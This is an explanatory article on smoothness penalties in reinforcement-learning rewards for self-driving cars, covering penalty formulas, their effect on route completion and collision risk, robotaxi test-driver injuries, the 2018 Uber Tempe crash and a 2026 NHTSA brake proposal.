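# Smoothness penalties and collision risk in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

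## What does it mean to penalise abrupt control actions?

A smoothness penalty is a term in the training reward of a self-driving program that subtracts reward when the car's commands or its motion change abruptly. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to collect as much reward as it can. Controllers trained this way often jitter, and *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes such oscillating actions as an obstacle to using such controllers on physical robots. A jittery car is also unpleasant to ride in. The penalty reduces the jitter and can help a car reach its destination. But it also subtracts reward for hard braking and sharp swerving, which are sometimes needed to prevent a crash. The amount it subtracts depends on details of the formula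 that differ between research papers.

### One simulated car

In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) trained a car to drive short city routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At each step, their program receives an observation of 99 numbers: 64 distances to the nearest obstacle in different forward directions, 26 numbers describing the route ahead, five concerning traffic lights, and four giving the car's speed and its current steering, throttle and brake. The program responds with an action of three numbers, which set steering between −1 and 1, and throttle and brake each between 0 and 1. The simulator then advances by 0.05 seconds and returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The function that turns observations into actions is called the policy. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

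The cycle repeats until the episode ends. In Saleem and Kim's evaluation runs, an episode ends when the car comes within three metres of its destination, hits something, stands almost still for 30 seconds without a red light, or reaches the 250-second time limit. Their streets contain no other vehicles or pedestrians, so the car can collide only with fixed scenery.

Training does not aim at the reward of a single step. It aims at the discounted return, the sum of all rewards to come with later ones counting for less:

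$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With the common choice of $\gamma = 0.99$ and 20 steps per second, a reward one second away keeps 82% of its value and a reward ten seconds away keeps 13%. Accepting a small penalty now can therefore be worthwhile if it avoids a large one later, but the large penalty counts for less the further away it is.

### The reward as a weighted sum

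Most driving rewards add up several terms. A simple version looks like this:

$$r_t = w_p\,\text{progress} - w_l\,\text{lane offset} - w_s\,\text{abruptness} - w_c\,\text{collision}$$

The number $w_s$ is the penalty weight. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite nine papers that set such weights by hand, and note that there are no intuitive guidelines for the right balance. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) still follows this pattern. Its reward combines speed along the lane, a bonus for reaching the goal, a small penalty for every time step, a term for staying near the lane centre, and penalties on harsh acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration, in metres per second cubed).

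The effect of a reward weight depends on the size of the term it multiplies, so *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) scales each term to between zero and one. Progress, the distance covered divided by the most the car could have covered in that step, gets a weight of 1. Lane-keeping and holding the desired speed share a weight of 0.25, and comfort gets 0.0625. A collision ends the episode and incurs a penalty of 25 to 50, depending on the speed of impact.

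### Forms of the penalty

The most direct form compares each action with the one before it, and takes either the absolute difference $|a_t - a_{t-1}|$ or its square. Saleem and Kim use both:

$$R_{\text{smooth}} = -0.08\,\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2 - 0.05\,|\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}| - 0.30\,I$$

The first part squares and adds the changes in steering, throttle and brake. The second takes the absolute change in steering $\delta$ alone. The indicator $I$ equals one when the car presses throttle and brake together. Suppose the car goes from half throttle to full brake in one step, with the wheel straight. The squared changes are 0.25 and 1, which gives a penalty of 0.10. Saleem and Kim multiply that by a weight that rises during training from 0.10 to 0.30, so by the end the manoeuvre is penalised by 0.03, compared with 60 for a crash. A penalty of this kind depends on the previous action, which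 is one reason to include the current steering, throttle and brake in the observation, because the penalty for a given action cannot be worked out without them.

Other rewards penalise jerk. *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McPhee and Azad, 2019) trains a car to join a motorway and subtracts $w_j\,|j|/3$ from its reward at each step, where 3 m/s³ is the paper's limit for passenger comfort and $w_j$ ranges from 0 to 0.015. The comfort mode in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) subtracts jerk squared, so doubling the jerk quadruples the penalty. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) uses absolute jerk but divides it by the largest value the simulated car could produce, which comes from switching from full braking at 4 m/s² to full acceleration at 2 m/s² within one step. If a step lasts 0.1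 seconds, that divisor is 60 m/s³. The penalty for a jerk of 3 m/s³ would then be a twentieth of the weight, compared with the full weight in Lin and colleagues' formula. Penalty weights from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the divisors match.

Abouelazm and colleagues average three ratios in their comfort term:

$$R_{\text{comfort}} = -\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{|a_t|}{a_{\max}} + \frac{|\dot\theta_t|}{v_t\,\kappa_{\max}} + \frac{|j_t|}{a_{\max}/\Delta t}\right)$$

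Here $a_t$ is the car's acceleration, $\dot\theta_t$ its steering rate, $v_t$ its speed, $\kappa_{\max}$ the tightest permitted curvature and $\Delta t$ the length of a step. The published equation lacks the absolute-value signs and, as written, would reward the car for braking, so magnitudes must be intended. Unlike a pure jerk penalty, the acceleration term applies for as long as the car brakes. If a car brakes at 6 m/s² for two seconds, with $a_{\max}$ at the paper's 8 m/s² and steps of 0.1 seconds, the acceleration term adds 0.25 to the penalty at each of 20 steps, or 5 in total before weighting. The jerk term adds 0.25 when the braking begins and 0.25 when it ends. About nine tenths of the unweighted penalty is therefore for braking hard rather than for braking suddenly.

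Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, leave the car's motion free until it crosses a comfort bound. They set six bounds, on forward and sideways acceleration, on total and forward jerk, and on how fast the car turns and how fast that turning changes. If the car exceeds $k$ of them, its reward for progress along the route shrinks by the factor

$$p = 1 - 0.5\,\frac{k}{6}$$

One violation reduces the progress reward by a twelfth, and six reduce it by half. In CARLA the reduction lasts for 500 simulator steps, which is 50 seconds at the rate used in training. The size of the reduction depends on how many bounds the car has crossed, not on how far it has crossed them, so once the car is over the braking limit, braking harder does not increase the penalty for that bound.

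What the penalty discourages then depends on where the bounds lie. For CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues allow braking up to 20 m/s² and jerk up to 30 m/s³, and they acknowledge choosing loose values so that the policy could keep to them. For nuPlan, a simulator built on recordings of human driving, the limits are 4.05 m/s² for braking and 4.13 m/s³ for forward jerk. The traffic simulation in Lin and colleagues' merging study treats 9 m/s² as emergency braking, which is well within the CARLA braking bound but more than twice the nuPlan one. Even in CARLA, the car would need at least 0.3 seconds to build up to 9 m/s² without breaking the jerk bound.

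### Absolute and squared penalties

The choice between an absolute and a squared difference looks like a technicality, but the two reward different driving. Suppose a car has to change its acceleration by an amount $D$ and does so in $n$ equal steps, each of size $D/n$. The totals are

$$\text{absolute: } n \cdot \frac{|D|}{n} = |D| \qquad\qquad \text{squared: } n \cdot \left(\frac{D}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{D^2}{n}$$

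For a car that goes from coasting to braking at 6 m/s²:

| Steps taken | Absolute total | Squared total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 3.6 |

Of the absolute and squared penalties, only the squared one gives a real incentive to change actions gradually. Easing into the brakes over ten equal steps incurs a tenth of the squared penalty for slamming on them. Without discounting, the absolute penalty is the same either way. With $\gamma = 0.99$, easing into the brakes lowers it slightly, from 6 to 5.7, because some of the penalty comes later.

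The absolute form does discourage going back and forth, because each reversal adds to the total penalty. A steering command that switches between 0 and 0.1 ten times receives a penalty of 1, ten times that of a single move to 0.1. The squared penalty for the same switching is only 0.1, because squaring shrinks small numbers. Compared with a squared penalty, an absolute one therefore discourages fine tremor more and sudden large moves less. *CORAL* combines the two for steering and uses only the squared form for the pedals. Before the stage weight is applied, its penalty for moving the brake from zero to full is 0.08 in one step and 0.008 in total over ten equal steps.

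The result applies to jerk as well, since jerk is the change in acceleration divided by the length of a step. In the merging study, going from zero to the full braking of 4.5 m/s² incurs a total penalty of $15\,w_j$ however the car spreads out the change, and releasing the brakes incurs the same penalty. The total squared penalty on action changes also depends on how often the policy acts. A half-second ramp takes five steps at 10 Hz and ten at 20 Hz, so doubling the control rate halves this penalty for the same manoeuvre.

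### Smooth commands and smooth motion

A penalty on changes in commands and a penalty on jerk measure different things, because a real car does not do at once what its controller asks. Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Longitudinal Dynamic versus Kinematic Models for Car-Following Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, model the gap with a delay and a lag:

$$\dot a(t) = \frac{u(t-\phi) - a(t)}{\tau}$$

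The commanded acceleration is $u$ and the actual acceleration is $a$. The delay $\phi$ is 0.2 seconds. The time constant $\tau$, which sets how quickly the car catches up with the command, is 0.5 seconds for a petrol car and 0.1 for a hybrid.

Suppose both cars receive a sudden command to brake at 6 m/s². A penalty on command changes is the same for both. But according to the equation, once the delay has passed, the petrol car's initial jerk is 12 m/s³ and the hybrid's is 60 m/s³. If the command instead flips between +1 and −1 m/s² every tenth of a second, the petrol car's acceleration settles into swings of about 0.1 m/s² either way, and the hybrid's into swings of nearly 0.5 m/s². A command penalty counts all the jitter in a command, though much of it may never reach the passenger.

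Many simulations leave out the lag between command and motion. In the merging study, the car carries out the commanded acceleration instantly, so any result about the commands also applies to the motion. In a simulator with more realistic vehicle physics, or on a road, the two differ.

What the penalty measures also depends on what the policy commands. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) explains that a policy can command the rate of change of the steering angle instead of the angle, and that the simulator then adds up those rates, which smooths the steering without limiting it. A policy can also command jerk, in which case penalising changes between successive actions means penalising changes in jerk. This is a much less direct quantity than the changes in steering and pedals that the same formula penalises in *CORAL*.

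### How common these terms are

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) sorts the reward terms used in about 100 papers that use CARLA. It lists 72 papers with a collision penalty, 21 with a steering penalty and four with a jerk penalty. One paper has both a steering and a jerk penalty, so 24 papers, or roughly a quarter, have at least one of the two. Five more entries concern braking, but that category includes rewards for timely braking as well as penalties for hard braking.

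A quarter is probably too high an estimate for penalties on abruptness alone, because the review's definition of steering cost covers large steering commands as well as sudden ones. A car holding a steady line around a tight bend is penalised at every step if the reward penalises the steering angle, but not if it penalises only changes in the angle. Abouelazm and colleagues, whose 2024 review covers a smaller sample not confined to CARLA, found both versions in use, along with nine papers that have no comfort term. They also cite two papers that penalise hard braking, and they warn that this penalty may conflict with safety.

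### Measuring the result

Route completion is the share of the planned route that the car covers before the episode ends. Saleem and Kim compute it as $1 - d_{\text{final}}/d_0$, where $d_0$ is the route distance at the start and $d_{\text{final}}$ is the distance left at the end. A car that crashes 90 metres into a 120-metre route scores 75%. The driving score, CARLA's main benchmark measure, also depends on route completion.

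A collision rate needs a stated unit, such as collisions per episode or per kilometre. Lin and colleagues divide by episodes in the merging study, and Saleem and Kim report the percentage of episodes that end in a collision. Because episodes differ in length, the same rate per episode can mean very different rates per kilometre. On Saleem and Kim's longest routes, of up to 150 metres, five collisions in 100 episodes would mean about one every three kilometres. On the routes of one to two kilometres that Jaeger and colleagues use for testing, it would mean about one every 30 kilometres.

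Collision rate and route completion need to be read together, because a car can avoid driving into anything by not moving. One of the comparison systems in *CORAL* came close to this on the shortest routes. Only four of its 20 episodes ended in a collision, but the car got stuck in eight, ran out of time in six and reached its goal in two. In Delavari and colleagues' list of evaluation measures, 35 papers appear under collision rate and 12 under route completion, with only three under both. Eleven of the 12 papers under route completion do report an infraction score, which counts collisions together with offences such as running a red light.

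Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would meet if both kept their present motion, so it measures danger before any crash has happened. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car 30 metres behind another that is 10 m/s slower has a time to collision of three seconds. Rewards often include this measure alongside the smoothness term, typically as a penalty that starts below some threshold. Jaeger and colleagues project every road user forward at constant speed for one second, and halve the car's progress reward if its outline overlaps another's in that forecast. Abouelazm and colleagues use a harsher version at intersections, in which both vehicles accelerate towards each other as hard as they can. This gives shorter times than assuming constant motion would for the same scene.

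## Is abrupt driving itself unsafe?

Abrupt driving can be dangerous. A hard stop can injure the people in the car, and it gives the driver behind less time to react. Self-driving cars also sometimes brake hard for obstacles that do not exist. Engineers therefore have reasons of safety as well as comfort to penalise abruptness in training.

### Injuries to test drivers

In 2026 the news site TechCrunch examined US Occupational Safety and Health Administration data on injuries to people who sit behind the wheel of self-driving test cars for Waymo and Zoox. It found at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. The injuries included sprains, back pain and whiplash, according to Gizmodo.

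Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries for 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Aggressive braking caused most of them, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. A driver in Phoenix was off work for over 150 days after the car braked without explanation. At least two more hard stops had no clear cause, which may mean the cars had detected obstacles that were not there. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist. SlashGear reports that they told TechCrunch the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026.

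Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to tens of millions of miles of development driving with human operators. Zoox said that it takes worker injuries seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few for the millions of miles its fleet had driven. Neither reply, as reported by BGR, includes the mileage for 2024 and 2025, so the injury rate per mile cannot be calculated. The companies were driving more test miles, so the injury count could have risen even if the cars had not become rougher. Workplace records also leave out passengers and do not show how many of the hard stops prevented a crash.

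A smoothness penalty could address only some of these causes. If a car detects debris that is not there, a policy trained to brake gently may do less harm, but the detection error would remain. Some of the sudden stops BGR describes came from what the companies' drivers call a "nogo" event, in which an internal fault shuts down the whole self-driving system. Changing the training reward would not soften these stops, because the policy does not command them.

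### Collisions from behind

Hard braking can also endanger people outside the car. In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Zoox. The agency had received two reports of motorcycles running into the back of Zoox cars that had braked suddenly, according to The Washington Times (2024).

The reason is simple. Suppose two vehicles travel at the same speed and the one in front starts to brake at a constant rate $b$. If the driver behind takes $t$ seconds to react, the gap shrinks in that time by

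$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, gentle braking at 2 m/s² shortens the gap by about 2 metres in that time, and the rear vehicle is then closing at 3 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s² shortens the gap by almost 8 metres and leaves a closing speed of 10.5 m/s. A motorcyclist following 10 metres behind would have about 2 metres left.

Uber's test cars had a similar record. Between September 2016 and March 2018, they had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, excluding one fatal crash. In 25 of the 37, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the fatal crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The test car was the striking vehicle in only two. Abrupt braking may not have caused all 25 rear-end crashes, because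 a car can also be hit from behind while waiting at a red light.

### The Tempe crash

Uber's engineers had tried to prevent unnecessary hard braking, and a fatal crash showed the risk of doing so. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the company's cars, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

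The software normally aimed for smooth motion but had a special procedure for emergencies, which it defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or jerk greater than 5 m/s³. When it detected one, it held back braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the second began.

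If the car could then prevent a collision by braking within its limits on deceleration (7 m/s²) and jerk (5 m/s³), it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, rather than braking at its maximum to make the collision less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. The board's 2018 preliminary report, quoted by KQED, gave Uber's aim as "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Engineers add smoothness penalties for much the same reasons.

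The car's records show how the procedure worked that evening:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | about 45 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicted no conflict |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Planned to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Found that it could no longer steer around her, and began action suppression |
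| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Handed over control when the operator took the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the alert because it was preparing for a right turn on its route. The perception errors had begun much earlier. Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

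By the time the system detected an emergency, the jerk limit alone ruled out full braking. At 5 m/s³, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough estimate from the recorded speeds is that the car would have reached the point of impact at about 35 mph instead of 39 if it had started to brake at once, with no lag in the brakes, and had kept to both limits. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted after the crash, the estimate falls to about 23 mph. Removing the delay would therefore have helped only a little unless the car could also brake more suddenly.

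The car might even have missed her, because slowing down would have given her more time to get out of its path. The Volvo had factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated how its braking system would have responded, with 20 variations in how the woman walked, and found that it would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

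The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road, not the braking design, as the probable cause. It attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. However, it separately concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads more dangerous.

Uber then removed the delay, raised the jerk limit and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, which is some evidence that the delay had not been needed. But Uber had also changed other parts of the software, and by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe.

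Engineers wrote the Tempe system's braking behaviour by hand rather than training it with a reward. The delay and limits they chose applied however bad the consequences. A smoothness penalty reduces the reward for hard braking but does not forbid it. A policy trained with such a penalty can still brake as hard as the car allows, and doing so earns more reward if a crash is expected to lose more than the penalty. The jerk limit in Tempe was close to the comfort bound that Jaeger and colleagues use in nuPlan, but exceeding their bound only reduces a policy's progress reward.

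The crash illustrates how a measure against false alarms can also weaken the response to a real emergency. It provides no evidence about whether a learned penalty has the same effect, or at what penalty weight. A single crash also can't show whether the delay did more harm than good overall, since that depends partly on how many needless hard stops the delay prevented.

### What the US brake proposal would test

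A proposal that NHTSA published on 26 June 2026 would no longer require a foot brake pedal in cars without manual driving controls. It would amend FMVSS No. 135, the federal brake standard for cars and other light vehicles, but keep the stopping-distance requirements for all the vehicles the standard covers. In its summary of the proposal, NHTSA describes those requirements as the standard's main safety purpose. They test something narrower than whether a self-driving car brakes hard enough when it has to, which a regulator could also test.

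The test method would change. For a car with a brake pedal, stopping distance is measured from when force is applied to the pedal. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that for a car without one, it would be measured from when the self-driving system transmits its electronic command to brake. The device that turns the command into braking force would replace the pedal in the standard.

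For emergency braking, the proposal therefore requires only that the brakes be strong enough. The test would not cover whether the software notices a hazard, or how soon and how hard it decides to brake. A car with Uber's one-second delay could pass, because the delay comes before the command. So could a car whose policy had learned to brake too gently, if its brakes responded properly to the test command. NHTSA's press release on the proposal, *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, states that the update ensures that the cars "can physically stop when commanded", and that the agency is developing separate safety requirements for real-world driving.

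The proposal is not yet a rule. NHTSA extended the original comment period, which ran to 27 July, by 30 days. The law firm Sidley Austin notes in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the existing brake standard still applies until a final rule takes effect. The firm also said in June that NHTSA had yet to propose performance standards for the self-driving systems themselves.

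### Needless and necessary abruptness

Whether a hard stop is worth its risks depends on what would have happened without it. Abrupt driving is necessary if every gentler response still open to the car would have made a collision more likely or more severe, and needless otherwise. Jittery steering on an empty road is needless, and so is hard braking for debris that is not there. An emergency manoeuvre, which means braking or steering beyond the comfort bounds to avoid an imminent collision, is necessary when the danger is real and no gentler response would work as well.

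A necessary stop can still cause whiplash or a rear-end collision, but these risks may be much smaller than the risk of hitting a pedestrian at 39 mph.

How hard a car needs to brake can also change within seconds. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, which identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started to brake more than four seconds before it. From that distance, steady braking at about 2.6 m/s² would have been enough to stop the car. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only hard braking could have made much difference. Better perception and earlier planning can thus remove the need for many emergency manoeuvres, but not all of them, because a child can still run out from behind a parked van.

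The car also has to decide whether to brake before anyone can know whether an obstacle is real, though an investigator may later conclude from a recording that the road was clear. That decision depends on how likely the obstacle is to be real and how much harm the car would do by braking for nothing or by failing to brake.

The penalties on commands and jerk described earlier depend only on what the car does, so a car that stops in the same way for imaginary debris and for a child loses the same smoothness reward. Discouraging the needless stop while still allowing the necessary one requires information about the surrounding traffic, which has to come from another part of the reward or from a separate safety system.

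## Why can a smoothness penalty help a car finish its route?

A simulated car can fail to finish its route because it leaves its lane, hits something, gets stuck or runs out of time. A smoothness penalty can make these failures rarer in four ways:

| Effect of the penalty | Why the car finishes more often | Evidence | Expected effect on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier steering | Fewer lane departures | Measured | None, or fewer |
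| More consistent actions | Easier exploration and learning | Partly measured | None, or fewer |
| Less braking | Fewer stops and timeouts | Inferred | More |
| Less yielding | Less waiting for gaps in traffic | Inferred | More |

### Steadier steering

In *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control*, Liang, Pei and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy in CARLA to overtake two other vehicles on a narrow road. The policy receives a small image that labels what the camera sees and returns only a steering command, while a separate controller handles throttle and brake. An episode ends when the car completes the route, hits something or strays too far over the lane boundary. During training, a person could take over, and the policy learned partly by imitating these interventions.

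The baseline trains two networks, the policy and a "critic" that estimates the discounted return of each action. Liang and colleagues added three components:

- **Hold:** the policy chooses a steering command at every third step, and the car keeps it in between.
- **Three-step targets:** the critic learns from three steps of reward at a time instead of one, to match the hold.
- **Regulariser:** the policy's training loss, the quantity that training minimises, includes the squared difference between successive steering outputs.

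They tested several combinations with the other vehicles driving at 5 m/s, the hardest setting. An episode can end in only three ways, so the last column follows from the other two:

| Added to the baseline | Finished | Collided | Left the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Hold | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Three-step targets | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| Regulariser | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Three-step targets and regulariser | 80% | 20% | 0% |
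| All three | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The car left its lane in a quarter of the runs without the regulariser and in none of the runs with it. This is direct evidence that steadier steering prevents lane departures, but the samples are small. The percentages are all multiples of five, so each row probably covers 20 test drives, and 25% would be five drives. If each row comes from a single trained policy, luck in training could also explain some of the differences.

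The full method finished every drive at each traffic speed tested, from 0 to 5 m/s. At 5 m/s its steering changes were about a fifth as large as the baseline's, and the car's turning rate was about a third as high. The baseline covered 68% of the path on average but never finished.

Liang and colleagues attribute this gap to the narrow lane. Even if a policy is broadly competent, oscillating steering makes the car wobble and eventually cross the boundary, which ends the episode before the overtake is complete. Lane departures account for only some of the failures. At 5 m/s, nearly four fifths of the failures among the baseline and four competing methods were collisions. For the baseline, lane departures outnumbered collisions only when the other vehicles drove at 2 or 3 m/s. Wobbling can also make the car hit the vehicle it is passing, but the results do not show how many collisions it caused.

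The smoother systems did not always finish more drives, either. LipsNet++, a competing method designed for smooth control, made steering changes almost twice as large as the baseline's. Yet it finished 20% of its drives, while the baseline and the other three competitors finished none.

In a second scenario the policy controlled only the brake, and a pedestrian crossed in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. All six systems avoided the pedestrian every time, so this test could not reveal any effect on completion. The full method roughly halved the jerk during braking, and its average time to collision was slightly longer than the baseline's (1.79 seconds versus 1.71).

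These results suggest that steadier steering can help a car finish, but they carry over only partly to a smoothness penalty in the reward. The regulariser is the closest equivalent, because it uses the same squared difference as the *CORAL* reward. But it is part of the policy's loss and not of the critic's value estimates, so unlike a reward penalty, it gives the policy no incentive to avoid situations that will later require abrupt actions. The hold does not penalise abruptness, since the steering can still jump by any amount at every third step. The overtaking task shows nothing about stopping or yielding, because the policy could not brake.

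*ZAPS-DA* (Shamass, 2026) tested a similar penalty, called CAPS, in the MetaDrive simulator, this time with a policy that also controlled throttle and brake. CAPS is again part of the policy's loss and discourages different outputs at successive steps and for similar observations. At a mild setting, arrivals rose from 83% to 93% and crashes fell from 9% to 7%. The other 8% of the baseline's episodes, which must have ended off the road or out of time, almost disappeared, so most of the gain came from reducing failures other than crashes. Shamass calls the gain only suggestive, because a comparison of the three training runs fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

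The benefit can also depend on which other techniques help the policy cope with a new environment. Hsu, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Image-Based Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Car Racing*, trained a miniature car in simulation and raced it on a real track, with 15 runs per setting. With randomly altered training images, the CAPS smoothness penalty raised completion from 0% to 100% in the slowest speed range and from 0% to 27% in the middle one, but did not raise it in the fastest. With a different technique that made simulated and real images look alike, completion in the slowest range was 73% with or without CAPS. In the other two ranges, CAPS led to one fewer completed run out of 15 in one and one more in the other. It did cut lap times by 14% to 22%.

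### Which oscillations each penalty removes

Slow weaving moves a car sideways much further than fast jitter. If the steering angle swings by $\delta_0$ to either side at frequency $f$, a simple model of a car with wheelbase $L$ and speed $v$ gives a sideways swing of

$$y_0 = \frac{v^2\,\delta_0}{L\,(2\pi f)^2}$$

If a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase travels at 10 m/s and its steering swings by 2 degrees twice a second, the car moves less than a centimetre to either side. If the steering swings only once every four seconds, the car moves half a metre to either side, which is enough to cross the edge of a narrow lane.

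Shamass uses the same filtering effect to explain why training leaves jitter in place. Smooth and jittery commands with the same average produce almost the same motion, so the critic doesn't push the policy toward the smooth ones. A penalty can then remove fast jitter without making the driving much worse, but the slower weaving matters more for staying in the lane.

An experiment with drones shows that different penalties remove different oscillations. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a policy flies a quadcopter around obstacles by commanding its forward speed, vertical speed and turning rate. The reward includes three smoothness penalties, and the researchers trained policies with each one removed:

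- Without the penalty on the size of the turning rate, the commanded turning rate showed large, fast oscillations.
- Without the "acceleration" penalty, which applies to changes in the commands from one step to the next, the oscillations were large and slow.
- Without the jerk penalty, which applies to changes in those changes for the turning rate, they were small and fast.

Each removal also increased the average angular jerk over 1,000 simulated flights. If the pattern holds for cars, the penalty on changes between successive commands should prevent the most lane departures, because it suppresses the large, slow swings. This is a conjecture, because drones turn differently from cars and Dutta and colleagues did not report how removing each penalty affected the share of flights that reached their goal.

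Steering penalties also appear where comfort is irrelevant. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists the rewards for GT Sophy, a program that drives in a racing video game. GT Sophy loses reward for changing its steering angle and for changing steering direction many times in a short period.

### Easier learning

A policy has to try actions it would not normally choose to find better ways of driving, and many algorithms add random noise to its commands to make it do this. If the noise is independent at every step, most of it cancels out. Twenty random accelerations of plus or minus 1 m/s², each lasting 0.05 seconds, typically change the car's speed by about 0.2 m/s, while a single one held for the whole second changes it by 1 m/s. With independent noise, the car therefore rarely attempts a complete stop or lane change, so it has few chances to learn from one.

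*Deep Deterministic Path Following* (2021) recommends slowly varying noise for this reason. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which describes a model that plans a car's path as a series of points, also limits random exploration to smooth variations. Independent noise at each point mainly produced jitter rather than different manoeuvres.

Two earlier comparisons, summarised in *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found that noise with a moderate correlation between successive steps worked best, so the smoothest noise is not necessarily the best. *Fade to... Red?* (2026) compared 50 schedules of correlated noise on four simulated robot-arm tasks, but one task accounted for most of the gains in learning, and many differences on individual tasks were not significant.

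These works all smooth the noise itself, but a penalty may not have the same effect. When the reward penalises changes in action, random noise lowers the reward, so a policy can get a higher reward by exploring less. Shamass observed a related problem with CAPS. The penalty made the policy less random, so the algorithm automatically increased the incentive for randomness. Training broke down at the originally published penalty weight, and the usable weights were about a hundred times smaller.

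Better learning can also help without any direct smoothing. In the overtaking results, three-step targets alone raised the success rate more than the regulariser did. Liang and colleagues also varied the regulariser's weight on a simulated robot-arm task, with the hold and three-step targets in place. The average return was 835 with no regulariser, 923 at a weight of 0.1 and 805 at 0.4. This fits the idea that a little smoothing helps learning and a lot hurts it, but the spread at each weight was larger than the differences between weights.

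### Fewer stops and less yielding

A car that stops has to brake, release the brakes and accelerate again, and a jerk penalty applies to each of these changes. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² and later pulls away at 2 m/s², the penalty at the highest weight in the merging study would subtract 0.5 in total, half the reward for a successful merge. Driving on at a steady speed would incur no jerk penalty. The penalty therefore discourages stops during training, including needless ones.

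A car that stops less can complete more of its route, because simulators end an episode when the car stands still for too long. Jaeger and colleagues end it after the car has spent 90 seconds below 0.1 m/s. Frequent but brief stops would not trigger their rule, though they could still make the car run out of time if the episode has a time limit.

Some designers penalise braking to prevent unnecessary slowing. *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the braking penalty grow with the squared distance to a pedestrian, so that the car does not brake too early. According to the paper, an unbalanced reward makes the car either too conservative or reckless. Other reward terms can affect stopping much more, however. In *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), the car loses 0.1 for each deceleration but 4 for every step it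 stands still. If a car trained with that reward rarely stopped, the smoothness penalty would probably not be the main reason.

Stopping can prevent a car from finishing its route. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that cars got blocked in 17% of CARLA scenarios. Sometimes the car pulled out to pass another vehicle and met oncoming traffic, and both drivers braked and stayed where they were. Other times it stopped partway through a tight turn, even when it had room to continue.

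Sisask and colleagues' comfort penalty applies only to acceleration or braking above 3 m/s². The policy can brake at 2.67 m/s² without penalty, so the penalty does not discourage gentle stops. Whether a smoothness penalty leads a car to stop less therefore depends on the penalty's form. They varied the comfort weight during training but did not report whether it affected how often cars got blocked.

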